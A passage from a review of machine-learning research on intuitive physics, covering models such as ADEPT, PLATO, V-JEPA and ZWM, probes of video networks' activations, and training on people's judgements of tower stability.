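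Sixty adults then rated their surprise at 64 of the videos on a scale from 0 to 100. In six of the eight scenarios, ADEPT separated possible from impossible events about as reliably as people did. One exception was a scenario in which an object passes behind a screen and turns up on the far side of a solid wall. ADEPT measures a mismatch in position as a straight-line distance and ignores any wall in between, so it can treat a short jump through the wall as a small measurement error.

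The comparison uses success rates for each type of scene, so it does not show that ADEPT's surprise scores matched people's on individual videos. It also cannot separate human expectations from real physics, because the two agree on these events, as they do in IntPhys 2. ADEPT does show that rough object shapes and a ready-made physics engine are enough for many of the infant tests. Because its physics was not learned, ADEPT cannot show whether dividing a scene into objects makes physics easier to learn.

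### PLATO: the objects come ready-made

Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, tested exactly that. Their model, PLATO, came from the company DeepMind. It receives a division of each frame into objects and has to learn how those objects move:

1. A mask marks which pixels belong to which object. An encoder turns the pixels of each object into a code of 16 numbers. The researchers train the encoder by having a second network rebuild the object's picture from the code.
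2. A buffer stores every code so far, in a fixed order, so that the third entry is always the same object.
3. An interaction network estimates how each object affects each of the others, one pair at a time.
4. A memory network, with a separate memory for each object, combines those effects with the object's history and predicts its next code.

Piloto and colleagues trained steps 3 and 4 only to predict the next frame. To measure surprise, they turned the predicted codes back into pictures and added up the pixel errors over the video.

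They also built the Physical Concepts test set, which covers five expectations, with 5,000 sets of four clips for each. As in IntPhys, the impossible clips are made from pieces of possible ones, but here the pieces are joined at a frame that two possible clips share, such as one where a curtain hides a row of objects. Every pair of neighbouring frames in an impossible clip therefore also occurs in a possible one. A detector that looks only for a jump at the cut, like the one that exposed the flaw in IntPhys, would not work here. The 300,000 training videos show objects rolling, colliding, stacking and falling into containers, but never the test events themselves.

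For comparison, Piloto and colleagues built "flat" versions of PLATO, which use a single code for the whole scene. One had as many adjustable parameters as PLATO. The other had a code of 128 numbers, as many as PLATO's eight object codes together, and about four million more parameters. This larger flat model was the stronger of the two:

| Accuracy (%), average of five training runs | PLATO | Larger flat model |
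|---|---|---|
| Continuity | 89.1 | 71 |
| Directional inertia (a ball bounces off a block at the right angle) | 72.7 | 69 |
| Object persistence | 67.8 | 51 |
| Solidity | 71.9 | 50 |
| Unchanging properties | 65.6 | 49.3 |

PLATO's lead is clearest on the last three rows, where the flat model scored at chance. On inertia, the two models are hard to tell apart because the flat model's results varied by about 20 points from run to run. A separate memory for each object should matter most when something goes out of sight, and the scores fit that, since the ball in the inertia test stays in full view. Susan Hespos, an infant researcher who wrote an editorial accompanying the study, told Scientific American that learning from experience goes far, "but only so far".

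The simulator gave PLATO object masks and tracking, which the flat models did not get, so some of the gap could reflect that extra information rather than the object-based design. Piloto and colleagues reply that PLATO showed no surprise at impossible events when they left its dynamics part untrained, so masks and tracking alone do not produce the effect. They also point out that the IntPhys researchers had earlier given masks to a model that did not relate objects to one another, and it failed too. These are good reasons to think that object-based processing matters, but neither result measures how much of the gap it explains.

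When its dynamics predictor was trained on only 50,000 video clips, about 28 hours, PLATO averaged 75% over the five concepts, no worse than with all 300,000. However, its encoder had already trained on every image in the full collection. Piloto and colleagues also warn against a direct comparison with infants' visual experience, because the training videos are so limited and artificial.

Piloto and colleagues then ran PLATO, with no further training, on three of ADEPT's eight scenarios. The videos included rabbits, bowling pins and a screen that rotates both up and down, none of which PLATO had seen before. It scored 97% on the full drawbridge scenario, 79% on a version that ends before the screen swings back, and 76.5% on the scenario with a ball and a wall. ADEPT's videos do not come in balanced sets of four, so a bias towards one kind of ending could have raised these scores. Still, success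 on another group's videos is better evidence of general knowledge than a higher score on videos made by the model's own developers.

Piloto and colleagues also report, informally, that in their early work the gap between PLATO and the flat models shrank considerably when the training videos closely resembled the test events. They suspect that dividing a scene into objects constrains the network and keeps it from fitting the details of its training videos too closely. If so, the division should help most when the test events differ most from the training videos.

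### Has the advantage lasted?

Predictors built around objects no longer need to be given object masks, as PLATO was. Slot attention, a method from 2020, gives a network a fixed number of "slots", each a list of numbers, and makes them compete for the parts of an image until each slot holds roughly one object. This requires no labels, so researchers can now compare object-based and patch-based systems that both learn from raw images.

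Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, ran a careful comparison of this kind. Their task is to answer questions about still images, not to predict motion, but it tests the benefit that people most often claim for objects, which is coping with new combinations of familiar properties. A network that has seen red cubes and blue spheres, say, must handle a blue cube. Kapl and colleagues started from DINOv2, a widely used general-purpose vision network that describes an image as 256 patches. They compared it with a version that compresses those patches into seven slots. They kept 20% of all property combinations for the test and trained on 80%, 40% or 20%. A second network, small or larger, learned to answer the questions. On CLEVRTex, the image set where slots helped most, the results were:

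| Accuracy on new combinations (%) | Small network: patches | Small network: slots | Larger network: patches | Larger network: slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of combinations in training | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| 40% | 58.8 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| 20% | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

With the small network, slots did better than patches throughout. With the larger one, patches did better when the training data were varied, and the two tied when the data were not. On another image set, patches caught up only with the larger network and all 40,000 training images. The advantage of built-in structure thus shrank, and sometimes reversed, as data and computation grew, which is close to what Sutton would predict. But with the least varied data, Kapl and colleagues found no setting in which patches clearly did better, even with three times the computation.

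A learner also needs to train on enough combinations to handle new ones well, even when its input is already divided perfectly into objects. Kapl and colleagues gave the question-answering network a perfect list of every object and its properties. On CLEVRTex, it answered almost every question about new combinations correctly after training on 80% of all combinations, but its accuracy barely reached 80% after training on a fifth of them.

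A network can usually predict where a ball will be next from the ball's own path, so it may learn little about collisions. *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) hides the whole history of some objects during training, except for their first moment, and has the network fill it in from the other objects. The network represents each scene with seven slots, each meant to capture one object. It was tested on CLEVRER, a set of simulated videos of colliding objects with questions about them. Hiding four slots raised accuracy on counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened had things been different, from 47.7% to 68.8% compared with an otherwise identical network trained without hiding. The gain depends on how well the slots capture objects. With slots from a different network, hiding two raised accuracy from 41.1% to 60.2%, but hiding four lowered it to 34.1%.

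Every network in that comparison used objects, so it can't show whether objects work better than patches. Nam and colleagues tested this in a simulated task in which a system plans by predicting the results of its pushes on a block. A predictor that worked on patches succeeded in 91.3% of trials. The same predictor succeeded in 60.7% when it worked on slots, and their own model, which also used slots, succeeded in 88.7%. Using slots gave the predictor about 1% as many numbers to process, and planning ran more than eight times faster.

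Designing a predictor around objects also has drawbacks that don't show up in PLATO's scenes of blocks and balls. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the work of modelling interactions grows with the square of the number of objects. Seven objects form 21 pairs, and 100 form 4,950. The approach also assumes that a scene splits cleanly into objects, but *DDP-WM* (2026) points out that this split is ill-defined for soft bodies and granular materials, such as sand.

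### Building in laws instead of objects

A designer can also build in the general form of physical laws and let the network learn the details. Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models*, did this for three simulated systems: charged particles on a ring, a grid of electric and magnetic fields, and shallow water. They required motion to follow from an energy function, allowed friction only to remove energy, and specified how quantities such as gravity enter the equations. The network had only about 9,000 parameters and had to learn the energy function, the amount of friction and the strength of the interactions. They compared it with networks of the same size without this structure.

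On the ring, the models ran for 50,000 steps, a hundred times longer than the training episodes. The structured model stayed within physical bounds in all five training runs, and the unstructured one in none. The sign of the particles' charge, which had been the same throughout training, was then reversed. The structured model followed the changed motion in all ten runs, and the unstructured one in two. In the water simulation, raising gravity from 1.0 to 1.5 left the structured model's error about the same but made the unstructured model's predictions useless.

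More of the same data would not help the unstructured model. Suppose a force depends on gravity, g, and every training example has g = 1. A law in which the force is proportional to g and a law in which it is proportional to g² then fit the data equally well, however many examples there are. At g = 1.5, the first gives a force 1.5 times as large as at g = 1, and the second gives one 2.25 times as large. To determine which law is right, a learner needs either examples with other values of g or a designer who supplies the form of the law.

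Sutton's argument leaves room for training on more varied data, since a general method can take in varied data as easily as more data. Wang and colleagues show that building in knowledge of the physics helps when such data are missing, but only as far as that knowledge is correct. When they changed a quantity whose role they had not specified, such as the exponent in the water's pressure law, the structured model's error rose about a billionfold. A model that they gave the missing piece handled the change. They also tried unstructured networks with up to 100 million parameters and found none that dealt reliably with the reversed charge, though they describe their results on scale as inconclusive. All three systems are simulations with known equations, the most favourable case for building equations into a model.

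## Can a machine learn object knowledge from video alone?

PLATO learned how objects move, but a simulator supplied the objects' locations. V-JEPA trains on ordinary footage of people cooking, playing sport and handling things, without object masks, tracking or labels. If it still develops expectations about objects, designers may not need to build them in.

### How V-JEPA learns

V-JEPA's training task is to fill in the missing part of a video. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, describe the procedure:

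1. A program divides a short clip into small patches and hides a large block of them for the whole length of the clip.
2. A network called the context encoder turns the visible patches into codes.
3. A second network, the target encoder, sees the full clip and turns it into codes as well.
4. A predictor takes the codes of the visible patches and guesses the target encoder's codes for the hidden ones.
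5. Training adjusts the context encoder and the predictor to shrink the average gap between guess and target:

error = | predictor(codes of visible patches) − target codes of hidden patches |

Nobody trains the target encoder directly. After each step, its weights move slightly toward those of the context encoder:

new target weights = (1 − α) × old target weights + α × context encoder's weights

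The error would be zero if both encoders gave every patch of every video the same code, but that code would be useless. The delay makes the target change slowly, so training is less likely to end in that solution.

Suppose a ball rolls past a tree on a windy day. A network that predicts pixels is penalised for every leaf it puts in the wrong place, though nobody could know where the leaves will be. A network that predicts codes can learn codes that leave out the leaves and keep the ball. Garrido and colleagues see this as a middle way between pixel prediction and hand-built object models. V-JEPA predicts an abstract description of the scene, as a hand-built model does, but it has to learn that description.

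To test V-JEPA, the researchers hide the later frames of a clip instead of a block, and use the training error as the prediction error in a violation-of-expectation test. V-JEPA is not trained to predict later frames this way, and a variant that was, by also hiding the last quarter of each clip, seemed to do slightly worse. Hiding scattered patches at random during training lowered accuracy by about 5 points on IntPhys, compared with about 20 points on ordinary video classification. Exactly what is hidden in training therefore seems to matter little for the physics tests.

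### The case that video is enough

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA on pairs of possible and impossible videos from three benchmarks. It picked the impossible one 98% of the time on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did barely better than untrained networks, as did Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which combine language and video. The researchers concluded that a general learning principle can produce an understanding of intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge.

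The 98% is the least useful of these figures, because image grain reveals which clips are impossible in the original IntPhys. The same flaw undermines the finding that V-JEPA matched or beat people on IntPhys's private test videos. The flaw can't explain the scores on GRASP and InfLevel-lab, but those are modest, and the researchers chose the number of context frames that gave each model its best result.

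The comparison with language-and-video models has also aged, since newer models of that kind score well above V-JEPA on IntPhys 2.

The results for single principles are more reliable, because Garrido and colleagues compared five trained networks with 20 untrained ones. An untrained network can score above 50% if the possible and impossible videos differ in some simple visual way. On GRASP's support videos, the trained networks averaged 98.1% and the untrained ones 58.4%. The averages were 74.9% and 55.3% on gravity, and 70.7% and 54.1% on permanence. Training did not reliably improve results on solidity, collisions or constant colour.

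V-JEPA thus did well when an object vanished or floated, and badly when one object had to affect another. Garrido and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Collisions may be rare in the training footage. The network takes in only three or four seconds of video at a time, at a low frame rate. It also can't take actions as input, so it only predicts events it observes, and a learner may have to handle objects to learn how they interact.

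They also retrained V-JEPA on random samples of HowTo100M, a collection of online tutorials with about 15 years of footage, to test how much video it needs. With a sample of only 128 hours, it still scored above 70% on every principle in the original IntPhys, though some of that score may come from the grain. But every run processed the equivalent of 30 years of video, so this network was trained on each of its 128 hours about 2,000 times.

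The type of footage also made a large difference. A network trained only on Something-Something, a set of short clips of simple hand movements such as throwing or uncovering an object, scored close to chance, and one trained only on tutorials did best. The tutorials were also by far the largest of the three collections, but the 128-hour result suggests that size was not the reason.

### Learning from what children see

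Internet tutorials are a strange diet for a learner, and infants do well on something else. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained a V-JEPA network on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from head cameras that three children wore for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. They compared it with three other networks on IntPhys 2:

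| Network | Training video | Hours of unique video | Accuracy on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Children's head cameras | 472 | 0.50 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Large mixture, mostly from the internet | 1.73 million | 0.52 |
| VideoMAE (predicts pixels) | Children's head cameras | 472 | 0.53 |
| V-JEPA | Tutorials | 128 | 0.54 |

The last network is the 128-hour one from Garrido and colleagues. It had scored over 70% on IntPhys and fell almost to chance here.

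Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount or kind of video may not be enough. They suspect that children learn physics partly by comparing their own movements with what they then see, and they propose adding data on actions and motion to the video. They acknowledge that SAYCam is far smaller than a child's visual experience and doesn't cover its full range, so more video of the same kind might help. They also note that the dataset contains only what the camera recorded, so the study didn't test whether data on actions would help.

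The study has a third, unreported limit. Xu and Cai, who later reused the network, worked out from its saved training state that it had processed about 467,000 clips of roughly two seconds each. That is about 260 hours, or little more than half of one pass through SAYCam. The tutorial network had processed about a thousand times as much. A score of 0.50 after so little training is weak evidence about what a network can learn from children's video. The failure of V-JEPA 2 is stronger evidence, because a shortage of footage or training cannot explain it.

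All four scores are also close enough to 50% that guessing could produce them, so the test can't show which kind of video is better.

Xu and Cai trained their own V-JEPA network on BabyView, a newer and larger collection of video from children's head cameras, for about 1,500 hours of exposure. Its accuracy on simpler videos improved only modestly during training. The source of the training video made no visible difference on one principle, the angle at which a ball should bounce off a block. All four V-JEPA networks in their comparison scored below 50% on it, including the two trained on millions of internet clips.

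Very little evidence exists on whether other signals help. *Time-JEPA* (2026) describes a version of this approach that also learns from physical measurements recorded over time. The model scored 57.8% on GRASP, 2.2 points above a matched network trained further on video alone, but chance can shift a score by about that much on GRASP's 2,048 pairs. The experiment also used measurements rather than actions, so it doesn't test what Su and colleagues proposed.

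### A different learner on the same footage

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, got much more out of children's video by changing the training task. Their Zero-shot World Model (ZWM) receives two frames 150 to 450 milliseconds apart, with a random 90% of the second hidden, and predicts the hidden pixels. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the visible patches of the second mainly add information about how things have moved. The network therefore learns to treat appearance and motion separately.

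This lets the researchers probe the trained network without labelled examples. To find the outline of a cup, they shift one patch of the cup in the input and see which other pixels the network predicts will move with it.

Aw and colleagues trained ZWM on 868 hours of BabyView video, about three months of a child's waking life. They tested it on short videos in which a hand moves one or two objects, for example by pulling away the lower of two stacked objects. ZWM scored close to 100% in almost every category. So did V-JEPA 2 with its usual internet training, but V-JEPA 2 trained on the same BabyView video did not. A ZWM trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks as the one trained on all 868 hours, even when it saw the child's videos only once and roughly in order of age.

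The test is easier than IntPhys 2. It gives the network the hand's final position, and a prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real second frame than the first frame is. Nothing goes out of sight, so it does not test object permanence, which a network with only two frames could not handle. But it tests force passing from one thing to another, which is close to what V-JEPA did poorly on.

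When the researchers spread the hidden patches evenly over both frames, the results got much worse, even though the children's video was the same. The design of the learner therefore matters at least as much as the footage. Aw and colleagues argue that their result lies between Sutton's position and the idea of core knowledge. They gave ZWM no facts about objects, but they chose a puzzle that separates motion from appearance and wrote the procedures for getting answers out of ZWM.

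Garrido and colleagues traced V-JEPA's success to predicting codes instead of pixels. ZWM predicts pixels, so codes can't be the only route.

### Reading a network's activations

A network may hold information that its prediction error does not reveal. Researchers can look for it with linear probes trained on clips labelled possible or impossible.

Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, did this at every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2. With V-JEPA 2, the probes' accuracy was about 50% in the early layers, rose sharply to 85–95% about a third of the way through the network, and fell again toward the output. A ball's rolling direction also became readable about a third of the way in, while its speed was readable from the start.

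Joseph and colleagues found that the network represents the direction of motion and whether an event is possible along almost unrelated directions in its activations. This suggests that it does not use motion to work out whether an event is possible, the way a physics engine would. They conclude that the network has separate, spread-out codes for separate tasks, and no compact set of physical quantities that it reuses.

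Joseph and colleagues used clips from the original IntPhys, where the impossible videos contain a cut, so a probe could have learned to detect the cut instead of the impossible event. They traced the ability to tell possible clips from impossible ones to parts of the network that compare neighbouring patches and moments, and detecting a cut would require the same parts. Their findings on speed and direction don't have this problem because they come from separate videos of a rolling ball.

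### Do video generators hold physical information?

Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, asked the same question about diffusion models. These models normally generate video from noise, but a probe needs activations for a real clip whose label is known. The researchers therefore ran the process backward, using the model to turn a real clip into noise over 100 small steps and recording the activations along the way.

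The probes judged single clips from IntPhys and InfLevel. Probes on WAN-1.3B, the best of three generators, were 81.27% accurate, compared with 71.36% for a V-JEPA 2 network. Probes on the compressed video that the generator takes as input scored 50%, so the information must arise inside the generator. On IntPhys 2, accuracy fell to between about 55% and 68%, and the generators only matched the other networks.

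The measurement is sensitive to how WAN is run backward. With 20 steps instead of 100, the recovered video still looked right, but the probe's accuracy fell from 82% to 57%.

In the same month, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, compared V-JEPA, VideoMAE and the video generator LTX-Video on IntPhys 2 and MVP, a set of closely matched video pairs. LTX-Video did worse than the other two. Besides linear probes, the researchers trained a more powerful "attentive" probe, a small network that takes the whole sequence of activations as input instead of their average.

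| Items fully correct (%) | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 94.4 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 51.0 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 89.9 |
| LTX-Video | 49.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 83.0 |

These scores are stricter than ordinary accuracy. An IntPhys 2 scene counts as correct only if both possible clips get a higher rating than both impossible ones. Random ratings would produce this result in one scene in six, so 48% is well above chance. An MVP pair counts as correct only if the probe gets both clips right, which would happen a quarter of the time with random guessing.

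LTX-Video ranks first on MVP and second on IntPhys 2 with the linear probe, but last on both with the attentive probe. Esmati and colleagues used linear probes, so the choice of probe may explain much of the apparent conflict between the two studies. The IntPhys 2 results are also noisy, since the test set has only 51 scenes and some scores varied by ten points or more between training runs.

### Why the type of probe matters

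The four-clip design of IntPhys shows what a linear probe can and can't do. Suppose a network's activations record only two facts: whether a ball went behind the screen (*x* = 1 if it did, 0 if not) and whether a ball is there when the screen falls (*y*, likewise). An event is possible when *x* and *y* match. A linear probe computes u*x* + v*y* + c, with weights u, v and c that it has learned, and answers "possible" if the result is above zero. To get all four clips right, it would need:

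- ball before and after (possible): u + v + c > 0
- no ball before or after (possible): c > 0
- ball before only (impossible): u + c < 0
- ball after only (impossible): v + c < 0

Adding the first two lines gives u + v + 2c > 0, and adding the last two gives u + v + 2c < 0, so no weights can satisfy both. The linear probe therefore succeeds only if the network has already combined the two facts into something like "match" or "mismatch". A more powerful probe can combine them itself.

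A good result with a linear probe is therefore better evidence about the network than a good result with an attentive probe. The attentive result shows that the network has kept the necessary information, but the probe may have computed the answer from it. Punzo and colleagues add that the attentive probe's greater capacity makes it hard to say why it does better than the linear probe.

MVP shows how much a probe of a model's activations can outperform the model's prediction error. Nearly all of MVP's pairs come from InfLevel and GRASP, where V-JEPA's prediction error picked out the impossible video in only 62% and 66% of pairs. A probe trained on about 3,000 labelled pairs got both clips right in 95% of pairs. V-JEPA's activations therefore contained the information needed for the task, or at least enough regularities of those benchmarks for a trained probe to exploit, but its prediction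 error did not reflect this.

### Why readable information may not guide the output

A video generator can encode the right information and still produce a ball that rolls through a wall. Probes show that activations correlate with a physical fact, but later parts of the network may not use that information. Hristov and colleagues looked for a link between V-JEPA 2's internal representations and its errors. They first predicted its error on new clips from scene type and simple visual statistics. They then added measurements of how far apart the network's representations of the clips were, which raised the share of variation in error they could explain from 0.771 to 0.774.

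Changing the activations is the direct way to test for an effect. Esmati and colleagues added noise to one layer of a generator at a time. In WAN, the probes worked best around layer 22 of 30, but noise did the most damage around layers 3 to 5. This is suggestive, but noise in an early layer passes through all the later ones, so it would probably do more damage whatever information the layer held.

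In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) shifted VideoMAE's activations along a direction learned by a linear probe, which switched the probe's classification between possible and impossible. But the probe's score is w·h + b, where h is the activations and w is the probe's weights, so adding a positive multiple of w to h raises the score whether or not the rest of the network uses that direction. VideoMAE also generated no video in this experiment to check.

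In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) rendered simple scenes of rolling, colliding and flying balls and trained probes on three large video generators to estimate physical quantities. The probes could read speed, direction, momentum and the strength of gravity, mostly from the 1–2% of patches around the ball. The researchers then started each generator from noise that would have produced a ball rolling left, and pushed its activations toward "right" during generation. In all three generators, this made the ball roll right more often than asking for it in the text prompt did. Pushing toward "left" never made the ball roll right. The generators therefore use the information about direction in their activations.

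Kneifl and colleagues could not steer any other quantity, so nobody knows whether the generators use the gravity that a probe can read. They also point out that their probes read physical states, not the laws that connect them. A generator might encode a ball's correct speeds before and after a collision in a real clip but be unable to work out the second speed from the first. They mention other possible reasons for bad physics, such as a poor mix of training videos. By their account, *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) traces some failures to parts of the network that fix an object's motion too early.

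### How far the conflicting results agree

Video alone can teach a network some of the principles. V-JEPA has no built-in knowledge of objects, yet its prediction error reflects support and gravity on GRASP far better than an untrained network's does, and V-JEPA 2 scores well above chance on continuity and permanence even on the repaired IntPhys videos. These results are enough to reject the strong claim that a learner must start with these expectations. They are weak evidence about whether infants start with them, because V-JEPA's training involved thousands of passes through the same footage or millions of hours of it.

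The evidence is much weaker for solidity and collisions, where one object constrains another. V-JEPA networks did badly on these whether they were trained on children's video or internet video, and on hundreds of hours or more than a million. More of the same footage is therefore unlikely to be enough. Other possible explanations are a missing action signal, too short a memory, too few collisions in the footage, and a poorly chosen training task. ZWM's success makes the last explanation more plausible than Su and colleagues' study alone would suggest, although ZWM's test was easier and covered only a fraction of a second. No study has yet trained the same network on the same children's video with and without a record of the child's movements, which would test whether the missing action signal matters.

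## Can a machine be trained on what people expect instead of what happens?

The networks described so far learned from what objects did, in real footage or in a simulator. A designer can instead collect people's judgements about objects and train a network to reproduce them. The network then learns what people expect, including their errors. How well it predicts what objects actually do depends on how often people are wrong and whether their mistakes follow a pattern.

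### Two training targets

Training a dynamics model means shrinking the gap between the next state it predicts and what the objects did:

dynamics loss = average of (predicted next state − true next state)²

An expectation loss has the same form, with people's answers in place of the true outcome:

expectation loss = average of (predicted judgement − people's judgement)²

The judgement might be a yes-or-no answer, a rating of surprise, or the share of people who expect a tower to fall. A designer who wants some of each can minimise a weighted sum, where λ lies between 0 and 1:

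total loss = (1 − λ) × dynamics loss + λ × expectation loss

Take a tower of blocks and a network that outputs a single number *p*, its estimate of the chance that the tower will fall. Let *y* be 1 if the tower falls and 0 if it stands, and let *h* be the share of people who say it will fall. The total loss for that tower is (1 − λ)(*p* − *y*)² + λ(*p* − *h*)², which is smallest at *p* = (1 − λ)*y* + λ*h*. With invented numbers for three towers, the best value of *p* is:

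| Tower | *y* | *h* | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top block mostly over the edge | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.975 | 0.95 |
| Neat, squat stack | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Staggered, but exactly balanced | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

For the overhanging block and the squat stack, the choice of target hardly matters. The balanced tower resembles one in Battaglia and colleagues' experiment that stood although people rated it among the least stable. For this tower, the network's answer changes from "stands" to "falls" once λ passes 0.625. At λ = 0.5 the network outputs 0.40, which matches neither what the tower does nor what people expect. A network with two outputs, one for each loss, could match both.

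A network trained on people's answers doesn't copy every mistake, because it learns patterns across thousands of towers. Suppose people answer correctly 63.5% of the time and their mistakes are random. The network would learn that falling towers get the answer "falls" 63.5% of the time and stable ones 36.5%. If it always gave the more likely answer, it would be right about every tower it could identify as falling or stable. But if people regularly mistake tall, stable towers for unstable ones, the network will learn to do the same.

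### Training on 10,000 human judgements

The 63.5% figure comes from *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025). About 100 people judged whether 10,000 simulated towers of two to four coloured blocks would fall, with one person judging each tower. About half the towers were stable, so guessing would have scored about 50%. Participants earned a cent for each correct answer, so the labels record their best guesses about the truth, which may differ from what would have surprised them.

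The researchers used these answers to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL, a vision language model, which takes in images and text and replies in text. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower task. They fine-tuned another copy on the true outcomes. Before fine-tuning, the model judged the stability of towers at about chance level. Training on human answers made it considerably more accurate about real stability, even for towers of five to seven blocks, and it ended up only slightly less accurate than the copy trained on the true outcomes. One would expect this if many of the human mistakes were close to random.

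To find out whether the model had also picked up the patterned mistakes, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues compared its answers with those of other people on new images. Simple agreement is a poor measure here, because any two observers who are mostly right will mostly agree. They used a statistic called kappa (κ), which subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

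Suppose a model judges 80% of the towers correctly and a person judges 63% correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 0.80 × 0.63 = 50.4% of the towers and both wrong on 0.20 × 0.37 = 7.4%, so we would expect them to agree on 57.8%. κ is 0 if they agree only that often and 1 if they always agree. If they agree on 65% of the towers, κ is (0.65 − 0.578) / (1 − 0.578) = 0.17. If they agree on 73%, κ is 0.36.

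| Average κ with people | New simulated towers | Photographs of real towers | Pyramids with a block removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on true outcomes | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Trained on human answers | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.01 |

Training on human answers doubled the model's agreement with people on simulated towers, so people's mistakes have a pattern and the model learned part of it. The reported κ is the average of the model's agreement with each person. Because individuals disagree with one another, even a perfect model of the typical person would score well below 1.

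The results on photographs are harder to explain. The model trained on human answers agreed more with people about real wooden towers and was also better at judging whether those towers would stand, even though its training labels were less accurate. Perhaps people rely on cues such as the size of an overhang, which look much the same in a photograph, while training on exact outcomes rewards a network for using details specific to the simulator. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they used only 100 photographs.

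Neither model transferred to the pyramids, where the question was whether any other block would fall if the red one were absent. People answered this correctly 72% of the time. The model trained on true outcomes failed as well, so the human labels do not explain the failure. A copy trained on a mixture of towers and pyramids handled both, so the model had enough capacity. Another copy, trained only on the true outcomes for pyramids, agreed with people on new pyramids at κ = 0.42. The researchers caution that larger models might generalise better.

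### Why a network may fill in the gaps in a shape

Some human errors, including one about the shapes of objects, also appear in networks trained without human judgements. Video games usually store two versions of each object, a detailed one to draw on the screen and a crude one, often called a body, to calculate collisions. People may do something similar.

Experiments that Yichen Li and others published in 2023 provide evidence for bodies. In one, 50 people saw an irregular polygon for a second, then a blank screen, then either the same polygon or one with a small triangle added. They noticed the triangle less often when it lay inside a notch than on a protruding part, as if they had already filled the notch in. In another, 178 people watched a polygon move toward a stationary one that had become invisible, and pressed a key when they thought the two had collided. They pressed about 31 milliseconds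 earlier when a notch faced the moving polygon than when a protruding side did, although the true collision times were the same.

In *Towards aligned body representations in vision models*, Gizdov, Procopio and colleagues (2026) tested segmentation networks, which mark the pixels that belong to an object, on the task with the added triangle. They trained six sizes of the SegFormer network, from 3.8 to 84.7 million parameters, and one network of another design to trace artificial polygons exactly. They measured how much the marked area grew when the triangle appeared. The networks responded less to triangles inside notches, as people do. This difference was smaller in networks that were larger or trained for longer. The researchers suggest that limited resources favour rough shapes in brains as well.

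Their follow-up, *Modeling the Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (2026), added the collision task and tested 16 networks from four families. Each network marked the two polygons in the still opening frame. A program then slid the marked shapes together at their true speed and recorded when they first overlapped. Early in training, the networks filled in notches too much, and the difference in collision time between notched and protruding sides was larger than for people. By the end of training it was smaller. All 16 networks matched the human difference at some point in between, and the larger ones did so sooner. The smallest SegFormer came closest at step 202 of 945, and the largest at step 102. Gizdov and colleagues chose the best point in training using half of the participants and checked it against the other half. The best networks came within 5 to 8 milliseconds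 of the human difference.

The match in the middle of training is weak evidence that networks and people represent objects in the same way, because any quantity that starts above the human value and ends below it has to cross it at some point. Simple geometry fits just as well. A standard smoothing operation on the exact outline, with one setting adjusted to the human data, came within 1.6 milliseconds of the human value. Filling every notch completely overshot by 413 milliseconds, so people seem to fill notches only in part. Gizdov and colleagues accept that their networks don't describe people better than the smoothing does, but they value the result for showing how a general learner could arrive at such shapes. The networks also don't reproduce the growth in people's error from about 21 to 53 milliseconds as the collision gets further away.

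The amount of training that makes a vision system trace objects most accurately is different from the amount that makes it agree most with people. A designer who wants the system to judge collisions as people do could stop training early, using a modest amount of human data to choose when.

### The same score with different errors

If accurate training tends to make a network less like people, a network could match people's average score and still give different answers. The Physion benchmark makes it possible to compare those answers. Its 1,200 test videos come from eight simulated scenarios, including dominoes, falling objects and draped cloth. The task is to predict, from about the first second and a half of each video, whether two marked objects will touch. About 100 people judged each video.

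Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, tested V-JEPA 2 and two other networks. They left each network unchanged and trained eight powerful probes on its activations, each from a different random starting point, using about 8,000 other videos labelled with the true outcome. They then took the probes' majority answer, as they did with people's answers. V-JEPA 2 scored 73.2% on average and people scored 74.2%.

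V-JEPA 2 disagreed with the majority human answer on 26.4% of the videos (κ = 0.48). If its mistakes were unrelated to people's, accuracies like these would lead to disagreement on roughly 39%. When Li and colleagues split the human raters into two random halves, the halves' majority answers disagreed on 4.8% of the videos (κ = 0.91). The network therefore shares some of people's mistakes, but far fewer than a second group of people would. These κ values are based on majority answers, so they aren't comparable with those for the towers, which measure a model's agreement with individuals.

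Much of the difference depends on the scenario:

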